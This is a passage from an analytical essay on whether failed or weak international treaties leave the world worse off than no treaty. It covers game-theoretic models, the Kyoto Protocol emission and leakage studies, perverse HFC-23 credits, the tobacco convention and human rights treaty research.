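The chance that the Forum displaced a strong treaty in 2000 was close to zero, because countries were so unlikely to agree on one. By Dimitrov's own account, the talks had stalled when the United States made its proposal. UN environmental negotiations usually proceed by consensus, which in practice gives each country a veto, and the opponents included Brazil, which has most of the Amazon rainforest. Canada and the European Union could have made a treaty without the opponents, but it would have left out much of the forest that most needed protection. Many of the campaigners who might have pressed for a global treaty did not want one either.

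Dimitrov's second argument is that the Forum could have done harm by taking pressure off governments, even if a treaty was out of reach. If the talks had openly collapsed, he says, the public and environmental groups would have known and kept pressing governments to act. This is plausible, but it requires evidence about what campaigners did afterwards, particularly whether they were less active than campaigners on subjects where talks had ended with nothing.

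The Forum did not stop governments from making forest policy elsewhere. In 2008 the United States extended an old wildlife law to prohibit trade in illegally harvested timber, and the European Union passed a similar law in 2010. The groups that signed the FAO-published declaration had asked for restrictions on that trade as an alternative to a treaty. Without the Forum, though, governments might have acted sooner or gone further.

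Dimitrov chose three bodies that fit his idea, so his cases show that empty institutions exist but not how common they are. He admits that intent is hard to prove. Governments rarely say that they want an organisation to be ineffective, and a mandate may lack powers only because each side vetoed what it disliked. For judging harm, though, intent matters less than how a body is used, since a deliberate decoy may fool nobody and a body created in good faith can still serve as an excuse.

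Dimitrov also considers the reply that an empty body may spread norms. Officials who meet every year to discuss forests may come to share an idea of good management, which campaigners can quote at home. In 2007 the Forum's members agreed on a non-binding statement of aims for all types of forest. If such statements influence behaviour, the Forum could have left forests slightly better off despite having no power. But the same statement could make a government look responsible without changing what it does, so we can't tell from the statement alone which effect was larger.

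### Distrust of later treaties

Failure can also put people off treaties in general. Dimitrov argued in *Hostage to Norms* that hollow institutions make people more sceptical that governments can solve problems together. In the forest talks, earlier disappointments evidently lost the treaty some of its natural allies. Environmental groups cited unfulfilled promises in existing agreements as a reason to doubt that governments would carry out a new one. According to the United Nations (2000) summary of a briefing during the last round of talks, a campaigner from Ghana named Okrah asked how far governments had fulfilled the agreements they had made since Rio, and why people who knew what to do, and wanted to do it, needed a law.

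Distrust caused by a failed treaty does harm only when it stops a later treaty that would have worked. If the later treaty would have been just as weak, stopping it saves time. Governments have also kept making treaties despite past disappointments. Dimitrov cites a count of about 1,300 multilateral environmental agreements, most of them concluded after 1972. Distrust may have weakened some of these or kept some countries out, but the total gives no sign that failures have discredited treaties in general.

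### Why governments sign treaties that are likely to fail

It is puzzling that governments spend years negotiating treaties they may not keep. Battaglini and Harstad (2020), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, suggest that such a treaty can help politicians win elections.

In the model, pollution from a home country harms a foreign country. The two governments negotiate a treaty that requires the home country to clean up and sets a sanction for failing to do so. The home country then holds an election between a green party and a brown party, which cares less about the environment. The winner chooses between the cost of cleaning up and the sanction, whichever it considers the smaller burden.

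Suppose the green party puts the cost of cleaning up at 4, the brown party at 8, and the median voter, whose choice decides the election, at 6. Suppose also that the green party complies when it is indifferent and the brown party does not. The table shows how the median voter fares under different sanctions.

| Treaty | Who would comply? | Cost to the voter if the green party wins | Cost to the voter if the brown party wins |
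|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody has to | 0 | 0 |
| Weak, sanction of 4 | Green party only | 6 | 4 |
| Weak, sanction of 8 | Green party only | 6 | 8 |
| Strong, sanction of 9 | Both parties | 6 | 6 |

With no treaty or a strong one, the rival candidates would act alike once elected, so the voter has no reason to prefer either on this issue. Under a weak treaty, they would act differently. A green government gains by negotiating a sanction of 8, because the voter would then rather clean up than pay, and only the green party would clean up. A brown government gains from a sanction of 4, because the voter would then rather pay, and only the brown party would refuse to clean up. If politicians value office enough, both kinds of government choose a weak treaty, even where a strong treaty or none would be better for the two countries together.

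Battaglini and Harstad also find that governments promise too much in such treaties. A government that expects a successor to deliver only part of the promise sets a higher target to compensate. The more politicians value office, the wider the gap between what the treaty requires and what the brown party would deliver. On this theory, governments can design a treaty expecting that a successor would fall far short of it.

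In the model, a weak treaty can be better than none. If the clean-up is worth 10 to the foreign country, a strong treaty produces a joint gain of 4. The green government's weak treaty produces the same gain if the green party wins, but if the brown party wins, the home country suffers a sanction of 8. If the sanction benefits nobody, as may be true of some trade restrictions, the weak treaty is better than none only when the green party's chance of winning is above two-thirds. If the sanction is a payment that the foreign country receives in full, the two countries together lose nothing, so any chance of a green victory makes the weak treaty better than none. If the clean-up is worth less than 6 to the foreign country, it is best to have no treaty, but politicians may still sign a weak one.

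The 1997 Kyoto Protocol negotiations partly fit this theory. American negotiators had aimed to keep emissions at their 1990 level until Vice President Al Gore took charge and pushed them to accept a 7 per cent cut. Gore was preparing to run for president and, according to an official who took part, expected climate policy to win votes. George W. Bush won the 2000 election and dropped the plans to ratify. A simpler explanation is that Democrats and Republicans disagreed about climate policy and each acted on their beliefs, so the episode gives the theory only modest support.

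Battaglini and Harstad's 2016 working paper also tests the theory on larger datasets. Across 151 countries and 31 environmental agreements, democracies were more likely than other states to sign within the first five years, as the theory predicts. The evidence that democracies sign less effective treaties is weaker. In data on carbon dioxide emissions from 143 countries, treaties at first appeared to reduce emissions more in democracies, but when Battaglini and Harstad allowed for lasting differences between countries, treaties appeared to achieve less in democracies than elsewhere. Neither set of results suggests that signing treaties generally increased emissions.

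## The view that it depends on how the treaty fails

Because supporters and opponents of weak treaties can each point to cases that fit their view, some political scientists and economists give no general answer. They try to predict whether a treaty will help or harm from what negotiators can judge before signing: how much the treaty requires, what happens to a party that breaks it, how long it lasts and how it is likely to break down. On this view, a shallow treaty that everyone keeps leaves the world much as it would be without one. A deep treaty without penalties tempts parties to cheat, and the damage depends largely on whether the others notice in time. A short treaty can do harm even if every party keeps it.

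### Depth and enforcement

The argument about depth comes from Downs and colleagues, who warned that countries may comply with a treaty only because it requires little of them, just as a school orchestra can avoid wrong notes by choosing easy music. They use a model of tariffs between two countries to explain why more demanding treaties need stronger penalties. Without a treaty, each country charges the tariff that suits it best. Near that level, a small change in its own tariff makes almost no difference to a country. A country that has agreed to a small cut therefore gains little by cheating, but benefits noticeably from the other country's cut.

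The model's equations imply that the gain from cheating grows with the square of the cut, while the gain from the treaty grows roughly in proportion to the cut, at least when cuts are small. If the countries double a small cut, each loses about twice as much in every period of punishment but could gain four times as much by cheating.

A threat deters cheating only if the cheater would lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating. Longer retaliation can sustain larger cuts, but governments care less about losses further in the future. Downs and colleagues assume that a loss counts 5 per cent less for each period of delay, so the losses from even permanent retaliation add up to only 19 times an undiscounted one-period loss. This limits the cuts the countries can sustain to about 37 per cent. The existence of a limit matters more than the exact figure, which would change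 with the assumptions.

Trade policy fits the theory well. The Uruguay Round of negotiations, which created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, lowered trade barriers further than earlier rounds and made penalties easier to impose. Before then, either party to a dispute could veto the ruling, and members had used sanctions only once. Under the WTO, retaliation would go ahead unless every member opposed it.

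Penalties also help explain the success of the 1978 rule on oil tankers' ballast tanks. Governments could bar a ship from port or detain it if it lacked the right certificate. Each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine for illegal discharges.

The Washington Naval Treaty shows what can happen when a deep treaty lacks penalties. Downs and colleagues describe it as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged a firm response to those officials knew about or suspected.

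The Mediterranean Plan against marine pollution was a very shallow treaty. Governments reached consensus on it by removing every meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution increased. Downs and colleagues call the plan an embarrassing failure, which is fair if it is judged by its own aims. But pollution would presumably have increased without the plan too, and by their own theory a treaty that requires almost nothing should have little effect.

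Some deep treaties have lasted without formal penalties. The START agreement cut the strategic nuclear warheads it covered by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues suspect that it was shallower than it looks, because the Soviet political system was changing so much that its earlier behaviour was a poor baseline. They also concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Such changes can remove the reason to cheat, so a deep treaty without penalties will not necessarily fail.

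In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) reports a broader test on 50 environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five of them had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five had vague enforcement provisions, and ten named a specific sanction or procedure. The correlation between depth and enforcement was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. Downs scored depth by how much members' behaviour had changed since they made the agreement, a measure he calls crude. It would also count changes that had other causes, such as the economic collapse that reduced Eastern Europe's sulphur emissions. The correlation also does not show whether penalties produced the changes or governments accepted penalties only where they already intended to change.

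Strong penalties might backfire if they kept countries out of a treaty. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues looked for this effect in more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer countries ratified treaties with specific obligations, but provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference. Offers of financial or technical assistance attracted more countries, as did procedures for settling disputes. Negotiators who drop penalties to win more members may therefore gain none by doing so. However, the study could include only treaties that governments had concluded, and Bernauer and colleagues accept that some of the hardest problems may never lead to a treaty.

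Governments may also keep penalties low on purpose. A politician who favours free trade knows that a severe recession could make refusing protection to struggling industries very damaging politically. It therefore makes sense to set a penalty high enough to deter routine cheating but low enough that governments would accept it in an emergency. Downs offers this as one explanation for the weak penalties in the trade rules before the WTO. Parties to such a treaty will break it from time to time, but it may still be far better than no treaty.

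### When a short treaty is worse than none

How long a treaty lasts can matter even if nobody cheats. In *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements*, Harstad (2008) shows that a series of short climate treaties can leave every country worse off than no treaty. He assumes that a treaty can limit emissions but cannot dictate how much each country invests in green technology. The Kyoto Protocol had this form, partly because governments find it hard to verify each other's investment.

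The harm comes about in four steps:

1. Countries know that they will soon negotiate new limits on emissions, but they have to decide now how much to invest in wind power, for example.
2. A country with plenty of wind power can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others will insist that it make the largest cuts. Economists call this a hold-up problem, because the others can capture part of the return on an investment once a country has made it.
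3. Countries also expect the treaty to reduce total emissions. An extra wind farm would then prevent less damage, so each country has less reason to build one.
4. When the limits take effect, countries have too little clean energy and must either burn more fossil fuel or go without.

The hold-up problem alone does not make the treaty worse than no treaty. Without a treaty, countries that invest also lose much of the benefit, because other countries respond to their lower emissions by emitting more. Harstad finds that this loss discourages investment exactly as much as the hold-up problem does. Investment under the treaty falls below the no-treaty level because countries expect the treaty to solve part of the problem.

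In an example with three identical countries, each wants 14 units of energy. It can build wind power at a cost of 3 per unit or burn fossil fuel, which is free but adds one unit of emissions per unit of energy. Any energy shortfall costs a country half the square of the shortfall. Climate damage costs each country half the square of the three countries' combined emissions. Solving a one-period version of Harstad's model with these values gives the following results for each country.

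| | No treaty | Short treaty | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power built | 6 | 4 | 10.7 |
| Fossil fuel burned | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Energy shortfall | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Cost of climate damage | 18 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of the energy shortfall | 18 | 40.5 | 4.5 |
| Cost of wind power | 18 | 12 | 32 |
| Total cost | 54 | 57 | 37 |

Every country complies with the short treaty, and combined emissions fall from 6 to 3. The best joint outcome is 1, so the treaty's effectiveness score is 0.6 for emissions, but its score for total cost is −3/17, or about −0.18. The treaty looks successful if judged only by emissions, although all three countries would have been better off without it.

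A short treaty can be better than none when countries are uncertain about the climate. If they learn after investing that the problem is worse than they thought, they can then negotiate a treaty and respond together. Without that uncertainty, Harstad's condition implies that a short treaty is worse than none whenever three or more countries take part. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, adds that harm is more likely when countries can easily copy one another's technology, since each then has even less reason to pay for its own.

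Governments should not necessarily walk out of talks on a short treaty, because, as Harstad points out, all countries gain by negotiating once they have made their investments. In the example, countries that expected a treaty have built only 4 units of wind power each. If the talks collapsed, each country's total cost would be about 68, compared with 57 under the treaty. The countries would have done better to rule out a short treaty before they invested, but such a promise is hard to believe when everyone knows they will want a treaty later.

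A longer treaty reduces the problem because countries can invest without facing new demands straight away. However, Harstad finds in *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games* (2010) that investment still drops as the treaty nears its end. He recommends strict limits that stay in force until the parties agree to change them. A country that has invested little will then badly want to relax the limits and will have to offer something in return, so countries that invested more get the better deal. In *Designing Climate Treaties*, a 2015 Belfer Center policy brief, he notes that trade agreements already work similarly. They seldom expire, but governments often renegotiate them.

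In Harstad's model, countries reach the best joint outcome for both investment and emissions when they promise very low emissions, invest heavily in preparation, and then relax the limits before they have to meet them. Such a treaty could look like a repeated failure to critics who compare its results with its promises.

All these results depend on strong assumptions. Harstad assumes that the countries are identical and that they all join and comply. If many countries stay out, the Belfer Center brief recommends a shorter treaty, because the members can hope others will join the next one. Harstad's evidence that governments invest less when they expect negotiations is also thin. The brief cites a 2008 New York Times report in which leaders who wanted concessions said countries like Denmark had an advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy. So governments use past investment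 as a bargaining point, but the report does not say that any country built less because of it.

### Which treaties officials will sign

Both the tariff model and Harstad's model assume that governments look ahead. In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2017) tested whether experienced officials do so when their own country might break its word. They recruited 95 Americans, with an average of 22 years' experience, from government, business and campaign groups, including former members of Congress and trade negotiators.

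Each participant read about an imaginary trade agreement. Half, chosen at random, read that an independent mechanism would promptly take benefits away from any country that broke the rules. The rest read that the agreement had no formal means of punishment. Participants estimated how likely they were to join, on a five-step scale with steps of 20 percentage points. The researchers then told them there was a 50 per cent chance that the United States would be unable to meet its obligations, and asked again.

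Willingness to join fell by an average of 0.74 of a step, or about 15 percentage points. Before the warning, 61 of the 95 participants put their chance of joining above 60 per cent, and afterwards 36 did. The fall was about 3 percentage points larger when the treaty included penalties, a gap too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues suspect that participants feared damage to their country's reputation or a loss of cooperation later. They measured patience by offering participants a choice between $100 within thirty days and a larger sum within sixty. The warning reduced willingness to join by about 11 percentage points more among the most patient participants than among the least patient. That fits the explanation, since damage to a reputation builds up slowly, but patient people may differ from impatient ones in other ways. The researchers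 had also told all participants that default could hurt the country's credibility, and this may have worried them so much that formal penalties added little.

The results suggest that officials decline to sign some of the treaties they expect their country to break. The treaties they sign will then tend to be shallow, or flexible enough to keep in bad times. This supports the warning by Downs and colleagues that good compliance records make treaties look more powerful than they are. But officials appear to avoid risky commitments even when no one could formally punish a breach, so governments may have taken a treaty's obligations seriously even if it has no penalties.

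The filter is far from perfect, since more than a third of the participants still thought they would probably join when default was as likely as compliance. Real governments take such risks too. The European Union joined the WTO and accepted its new food safety rules even though its existing ban on hormone-treated beef probably violated them, as a WTO dispute later confirmed. The experiment also covered only Americans, a single trade scenario and default by the participants' own country. Officials who are reluctant to break a promise may be much more willing to join when the risk is that a rival will default.

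Filtering also biases the historical record of failed treaties. If officials turn down many of the treaties they expect to break, a larger share of the failures that do occur will result from surprises, such as a financial crisis or a change of government. A government considering a treaty it doubts it can keep should be careful about taking reassurance from those cases.

### A failed treaty and a bad bet

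Signing a doubtful treaty can be a reasonable decision even if a failed treaty is worse than none. When governments sign, they do not know whether the treaty will fail, so they have to weigh the possible harm against the chance of success. Suppose that success is worth 100, no treaty is worth 0 and a failed treaty is worth −20. If the chance of success is p, the expected value of signing is

100p − 20(1 − p) = 120p − 20

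The average value of signing is above zero when p, the chance of success, is more than 1/6, or about 17 per cent. A treaty with a 25 per cent chance of success will probably fail and leave the world worse off than no treaty, but signing it is still worth 10 on average.

The answer changes if governments have a better option than giving up. Suppose that if they refused the draft and held out for better terms, they would have a 30 per cent chance of a successful treaty and would otherwise end up with none. Holding out is then worth 30 on average, so signing is better only if 120p − 20 is more than 30, which requires a chance of success above about 42 per cent. Signing the treaty with a 25 per cent chance is now worse than holding out, although its chance of success and the harm from its failure are the same as before.

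The reverse can also happen. A failed treaty worth 10 is better than none, so signing always beats having no treaty. But governments that could hold out should still refuse the draft if its chance of success is below 22 per cent. The table shows how this threshold changes with the value of a failed treaty, including a case where failure would be disastrous.

| Value of a failed treaty | Chance of success needed to beat no treaty | Chance of success needed to beat holding out |
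|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 22% |
| −20 | 17% | 42% |
| −200 | 67% | 77% |

People who disagree about whether to sign may therefore agree about how much harm a failed treaty does. One side may just be more hopeful about the draft or about getting a better one. The chance of a better treaty is particularly hard to estimate because it depends on what other governments would accept after a refusal. The comparison also assumes that signing rules out the better treaty and that delay does no harm.

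A single value for failure also hides the differences central to the conditional view. The −20 could be an average of two different outcomes. Suppose that if the treaty fails, there is an 80 per cent chance that the parties openly ignore it, which leaves the world as it would have been without a treaty, and a 20 per cent chance that one party cheats in secret while the others hold back, an outcome worth −100. If inspectors could expose the cheating early enough for the others to protect themselves, the average value of failure would rise from −20 to 0, even if the treaty were no more likely to succeed. Any chance of success would then make signing better than no treaty, and the chance needed to beat holding out would fall from 42 to 30 per cent.

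## Whether treaties that miss their goals change behaviour

Models and individual cases show that a failed treaty can help or harm, but they don't show how often each happens. To find out, researchers compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that stayed out, or compare the years before and after a treaty.

The broadest survey of this work is a 2022 meta-analysis by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues, which pooled the results of earlier studies. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman writes that the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects. Poirier said in an interview for Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to pool. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

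Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. In the other five policy areas, the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. The table uses counts from Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, a press report on the study.

| Policy area | Treaties | Treaties with enforcement | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Intended effects |
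| Environment | 5 | 2 | No significant effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 | No significant effect in any of the four |

Some treaties appeared to do harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman single out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Countries that joined it had worse human rights practices, more child labour and no better health. Down To Earth also lists the American and European human rights conventions and the UN covenant on economic and social rights, and ABC 17 News adds the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in war, and the covenant on civil and political rights. Membership of a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), was associated with one of the largest reductions in child labour.

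Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences if they ignore the treaties. Such a treaty may attract repressive governments without making them more repressive. It does harm only if the rewards help them stay in power or give them cover for abuses they would otherwise have avoided.

### How much the meta-analysis can settle

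The results provide very little evidence about arms control. The published counts combine security treaties with three other kinds, and the team included only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes SALT I, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and other agreements between Washington and Moscow. The team's original plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), also limited the search to outcomes connected with health or its social causes. Those outcomes included armed conflict, but the plan might have excluded a study of warhead numbers.

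The finding about enforcement also rests on few cases. Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. But only two of those 33 treaties had any enforcement, and both were environmental. Governments may also have accepted penalties only where they already meant to comply, and the same problem affects Downs's correlation between depth and enforcement. Poirier told Nautilus that trade treaties worked with or without enforcement.

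Böhmelt (2026), in *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness*, compared the performance of six international environmental organisations from 2008 to 2018 with fine-particle pollution in the countries they served. Moving from the worst performance to the best lowered predicted pollution by only 3 per cent, from about 26.3 to 25.5 units. Organisations performed better when they had more money and more freedom from member states in setting policy, which is consistent with Dimitrov's complaint about bodies that governments leave without powers.

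Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signing found the largest changes, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none. Hoffman and Poirier infer that treaties work mainly through the attention and contact that negotiations create, and less through legal obligation. If so, a treaty that never enters into force could still do some good. But governments may sign when they are already changing their policies, which would produce the same pattern.

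Even the favourable result for trade does not hold in every study. *Does the WTO promote trade?*, by Campos, Larch and colleagues, collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization and GATT, and found that they varied widely in size and differed on whether trade rose or fell.

The pooling method may also favour trade treaties. To compare outcomes as different as tariffs and torture, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A treaty that raises trade by 2 per cent, with a standard error of 0.5 points, gets a Z-statistic of 4, while one that reduces torture by 10 per cent, with a standard error of 8 points, gets 1.25. Precise data therefore raise the statistic as much as large effects do, and governments record trade far more carefully than torture.

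### Why no average effect does not mean harm

A treaty with no effect is worse than no treaty only because making it uses resources, including time the diplomats could have spent on something else. Poirier and Hoffman take this into account and conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort if they lack enforcement.

A result can also fail to be significant because the data are too noisy. If emissions normally vary by several per cent from year to year, a 2 per cent cut from a treaty may be undetectable. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If five treaties improve matters by 10 per cent and five worsen them by 10 per cent, the average is zero although every treaty made a difference. A government therefore cannot conclude from a zero average that a particular draft would do harm, though none of this shows that the treaties in the meta-analysis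 did any good.

Most of the pooled studies also had to deal with selection, since members and non-members differ before a treaty has any effect. A treaty looks better than it is if willing countries join, and worse if bad governments join for cover. In its plan, the Hoffman team expected to find no randomised trials, since nobody can assign countries to a treaty by lot. Researchers have to correct for selection statistically, and the results can depend heavily on how they do it, as the Kyoto Protocol shows.

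### Kyoto and emissions

Under the Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, 37 industrialised countries agreed to bring their emissions in 2008 to 2012 to an average of 5.2 per cent below the 1990 level. As a group they did so easily, but their emissions were already 11.2 per cent below that level by 1994, according to Climate Foresight's *Success or failure?*, largely because the Soviet bloc's economies had collapsed. World emissions were 44 per cent higher in 2012 than in 1997. Neither the group's cut nor the global rise measures the protocol's effect. UN Climate Change's *Emission Reductions under the Kyoto Protocol Pave the Way for Increased Ambition* (2024) reports an average cut of 22 per cent by the countries in the second period, from 2013 to 2020, but that figure doesn't measure the effect either, because it is also a comparison with 1990.

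Several early studies used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members. Suppose members' emissions rise from 100 to 103 after a treaty while non-members' rise from 100 to 130. The estimated effect of the treaty is a reduction of 27 in members' emissions. This estimate is right only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the treaty. If members' emissions had also grown by 3 per cent in the previous decade, and non-members' by 30 per cent, the treaty probably did not reduce emissions.

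In *What a Difference Kyoto Made*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) tried to avoid selection bias by using membership of the International Criminal Court to predict ratification of Kyoto, assuming that membership does not itself affect emissions. Both the court and Kyoto raised worries about national sovereignty, so a government relaxed about one was likely to be relaxed about the other. Their work and two related studies estimate that Kyoto cut members' carbon dioxide emissions by 7 to 10 per cent. The weak point is the assumption about the court, because many European governments that joined it were also passing climate and energy laws, which they might have passed without Kyoto.

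Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, argue that those estimates are spurious. Emissions in countries with targets had been fairly stable before Kyoto, while emissions elsewhere had been rising, and once Almer and Winkler balanced these earlier trends, the effect vanished. They then built a "synthetic" twin for each of 15 Western countries, a weighted average of places without targets:

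effect = Y − (w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₙYₙ)

Here Y is the country's emissions after the treaty, Y₁ to Yₙ are emissions in places without targets, and the weights w are zero or more and add up to 1. The researchers choose weights that make the twin match the country as closely as possible before the treaty. If a blend of 60 per cent of one place and 40 per cent of another matches well, and their emissions later reach 110 and 100, the twin's emissions are 106. If the country's emissions are 103, the treaty's estimated effect is a cut of 3.

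Almer and Winkler built some of their twins from American states, which are rich and industrialised like the countries with targets but had no obligations, because the United States never ratified the treaty. They found no significant and lasting effect in any of the 15 countries, whether they dated the treaty from its adoption, each country's ratification or its entry into force. The method can detect a large shock, since it picked up the effect of the Soviet collapse on Poland's emissions.

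Random variation in one country's emissions can hide a modest cut that becomes visible when researchers look at many countries together. Maamoun (2019) took this approach in *The Kyoto protocol*, using a related method, and found that emissions in the ratifying industrialised countries were about 7 per cent below what they would have been without the protocol. Winkler told Climate Foresight that even the studies that find an effect find relatively small gains, and that the targets were too conservative.

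The most recent estimate is higher but harder to interpret. In *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*, Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026) used data on 197 countries from 1990 to 2020 and a version of difference-in-differences designed for countries that join at different times. They found that ratification was associated with about 9 per cent less carbon dioxide. But they included ratification by countries such as China, which had no target to meet, so the estimate cannot isolate the effect of binding limits. Almost every country eventually ratified, so the comparison is mainly between early and late ratifiers.

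Nguyen and colleagues found no clear effect from the Doha Amendment, which set targets for the second period. Japan, Russia and the United States did not take part, and the amendment formally entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

These studies suggest that Kyoto's effect on its members' emissions was somewhere between no detectable change and a cut of just under a tenth. None of them finds that the treaty raised members' emissions on average. But cuts by members help the climate only if emissions elsewhere do not rise by as much.

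### Emissions that moved abroad

Leakage occurs when a limit on emissions in one place increases them elsewhere, for instance when a steel buyer in a country with a target switches to a supplier in a country without one. To measure it, Aichele and Felbermayr estimated how much carbon was released in producing traded goods. Kyoto commitments caused an increase of about 8 per cent in the carbon embodied in members' imports from countries without commitments, and made those imports about 3 per cent more carbon-intensive.

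On the economics site VoxEU, the two economists compared this with the domestic saving. Their estimates of that saving ranged from 0 to 9 per cent of emissions, with a median of 2.85 per cent. At the median, extra carbon imports cancelled about 40 per cent of the saving, leaving a net cut of roughly 1.7 per cent. At the highest estimate, they cancelled about 12 per cent of the saving, leaving a net cut of nearly 8 per cent.

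Extra carbon imports came to about 1.1 per cent of members' domestic emissions, so Kyoto reduced world emissions only if it cut emissions at home by more than that. If Almer and Winkler are right that the domestic effect was close to zero, the protocol could have left the climate slightly worse off than no treaty. It is possible but a little implausible that both results hold, because the limits would have to be too weak to change emissions at home yet strong enough to push production abroad.

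Leakage also makes the other estimates harder to trust. If it raised emissions in the comparison countries, the estimates overstate the protocol's effect on members. Other influences lead them to understate it. Kyoto paid for some emission cuts in developing countries, and it may have raised awareness of climate change worldwide. Almer and Winkler remark that measuring the protocol's total effect would require a twin Earth without Kyoto.

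### Credits for making a waste gas

Kyoto let countries with targets buy credits from projects that reduced emissions elsewhere. Some of the most lucrative projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. HFC-23 warms the climate so strongly that destroying one tonne earned thousands of credits. These credits could be worth more than the cost of destroying the gas, which gave factories a reason to produce more of it in order to destroy it.

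Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories in developing countries produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it under the protocol's Clean Development Mechanism. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, studied Russian plants, which earned credits under a separate scheme. According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, these plants generated far more waste gas after crediting began in 2008.

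This was a serious flaw, but it did not necessarily make Kyoto worse than no treaty. For example, a factory that would have released waste gas equivalent to 10 units of carbon dioxide might produce 15 units because of the credits, destroy them all and sell 15 credits. A country that Kyoto would otherwise have required to cut its emissions by 15 units could then buy the credits and cut nothing. Total emissions would still be 10 units lower than with no treaty, because the factory would release none of its gas.

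The accounts show a reduction of 15, but the real reduction is 10 because the other 5 units would never have existed. If the factory would have destroyed its original 10 units anyway, the real reduction is zero. In both cases the buyer emits only what it would have emitted without a treaty. Bogus credits can therefore cancel all of a treaty's benefit, but they leave the world worse off than it would be without a treaty only if they have some further effect. For example, some of the extra gas might escape, or a government whose factories are paid to destroy the gas might delay a law requiring them to destroy it without payment.

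### The tobacco convention

Governments adopted the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003. It promotes measures such as higher tobacco taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free workplaces, and national studies have found that these reduce smoking when governments carry them out fully. But almost every country has joined the convention, so researchers have few non-members to compare with its 181 parties.

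Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, compared each group of countries with its own past. They collected figures on cigarette consumption from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries, which account for more than 95 per cent of the world's cigarettes. Consumption per adult had been falling worldwide since about 1985, so a fall after 2003 would not by itself show that the convention had worked. They therefore used an interrupted time series analysis, projecting the earlier trend forward and testing whether consumption fell faster after the convention.

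They found no significant change worldwide. The result was the same when they moved the starting point to 1999, when negotiations began, or to the year the convention became binding in each country. The global estimate pointed towards a slower decline, but chance could explain that.

A second method predicted cigarette consumption from each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development, using the relationships that held before 2003. By 2008, the average adult worldwide was smoking about 150 more cigarettes a year than the model predicted. This gap was within the model's 95 per cent margin of 364 cigarettes, so the method would not have detected an effect of even 200 or 300 cigarettes per adult in either direction.

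The world figure combines sharply different results for richer and poorer countries. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while those in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Both differences were outside the margin of error. Smoking was lower than forecast in Europe and higher than forecast in Asia.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest that stricter rules in rich countries may have led tobacco companies to concentrate on poorer ones. If the convention caused that shift, it helped people in rich countries at the expense of a far larger number of adults in poorer ones, and the world could have ended up worse off. But quickly rising incomes also made cigarettes more affordable in many of the poorer countries, and the European Union required new members to have strict tobacco laws regardless of the convention.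 Hoffman and colleagues accept that they cannot say what caused either change, and that ten years may have been too short to see the convention's full effect.

Some benefits of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) would not show up quickly in cigarette sales. Governments can cite the convention when companies challenge their laws. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes it as of paramount importance in Uruguay's defence of its tobacco controls. A ruling in the government's favour protects an existing law and may encourage other governments to pass one, so its effect on smoking could take many years to appear.

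### The dispute over human rights treaties

Evidence that treaties make things worse has come mainly from research on human rights. In 2002 Oona Hathaway published a study of torture, genocide, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation in 166 countries over nearly forty years. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But when Hathaway allowed for other influences, countries that had ratified often had worse ratings than she would have expected. She argued that ratifying gives a government an easy way to express support for a right, which can relieve the pressure to respect it.

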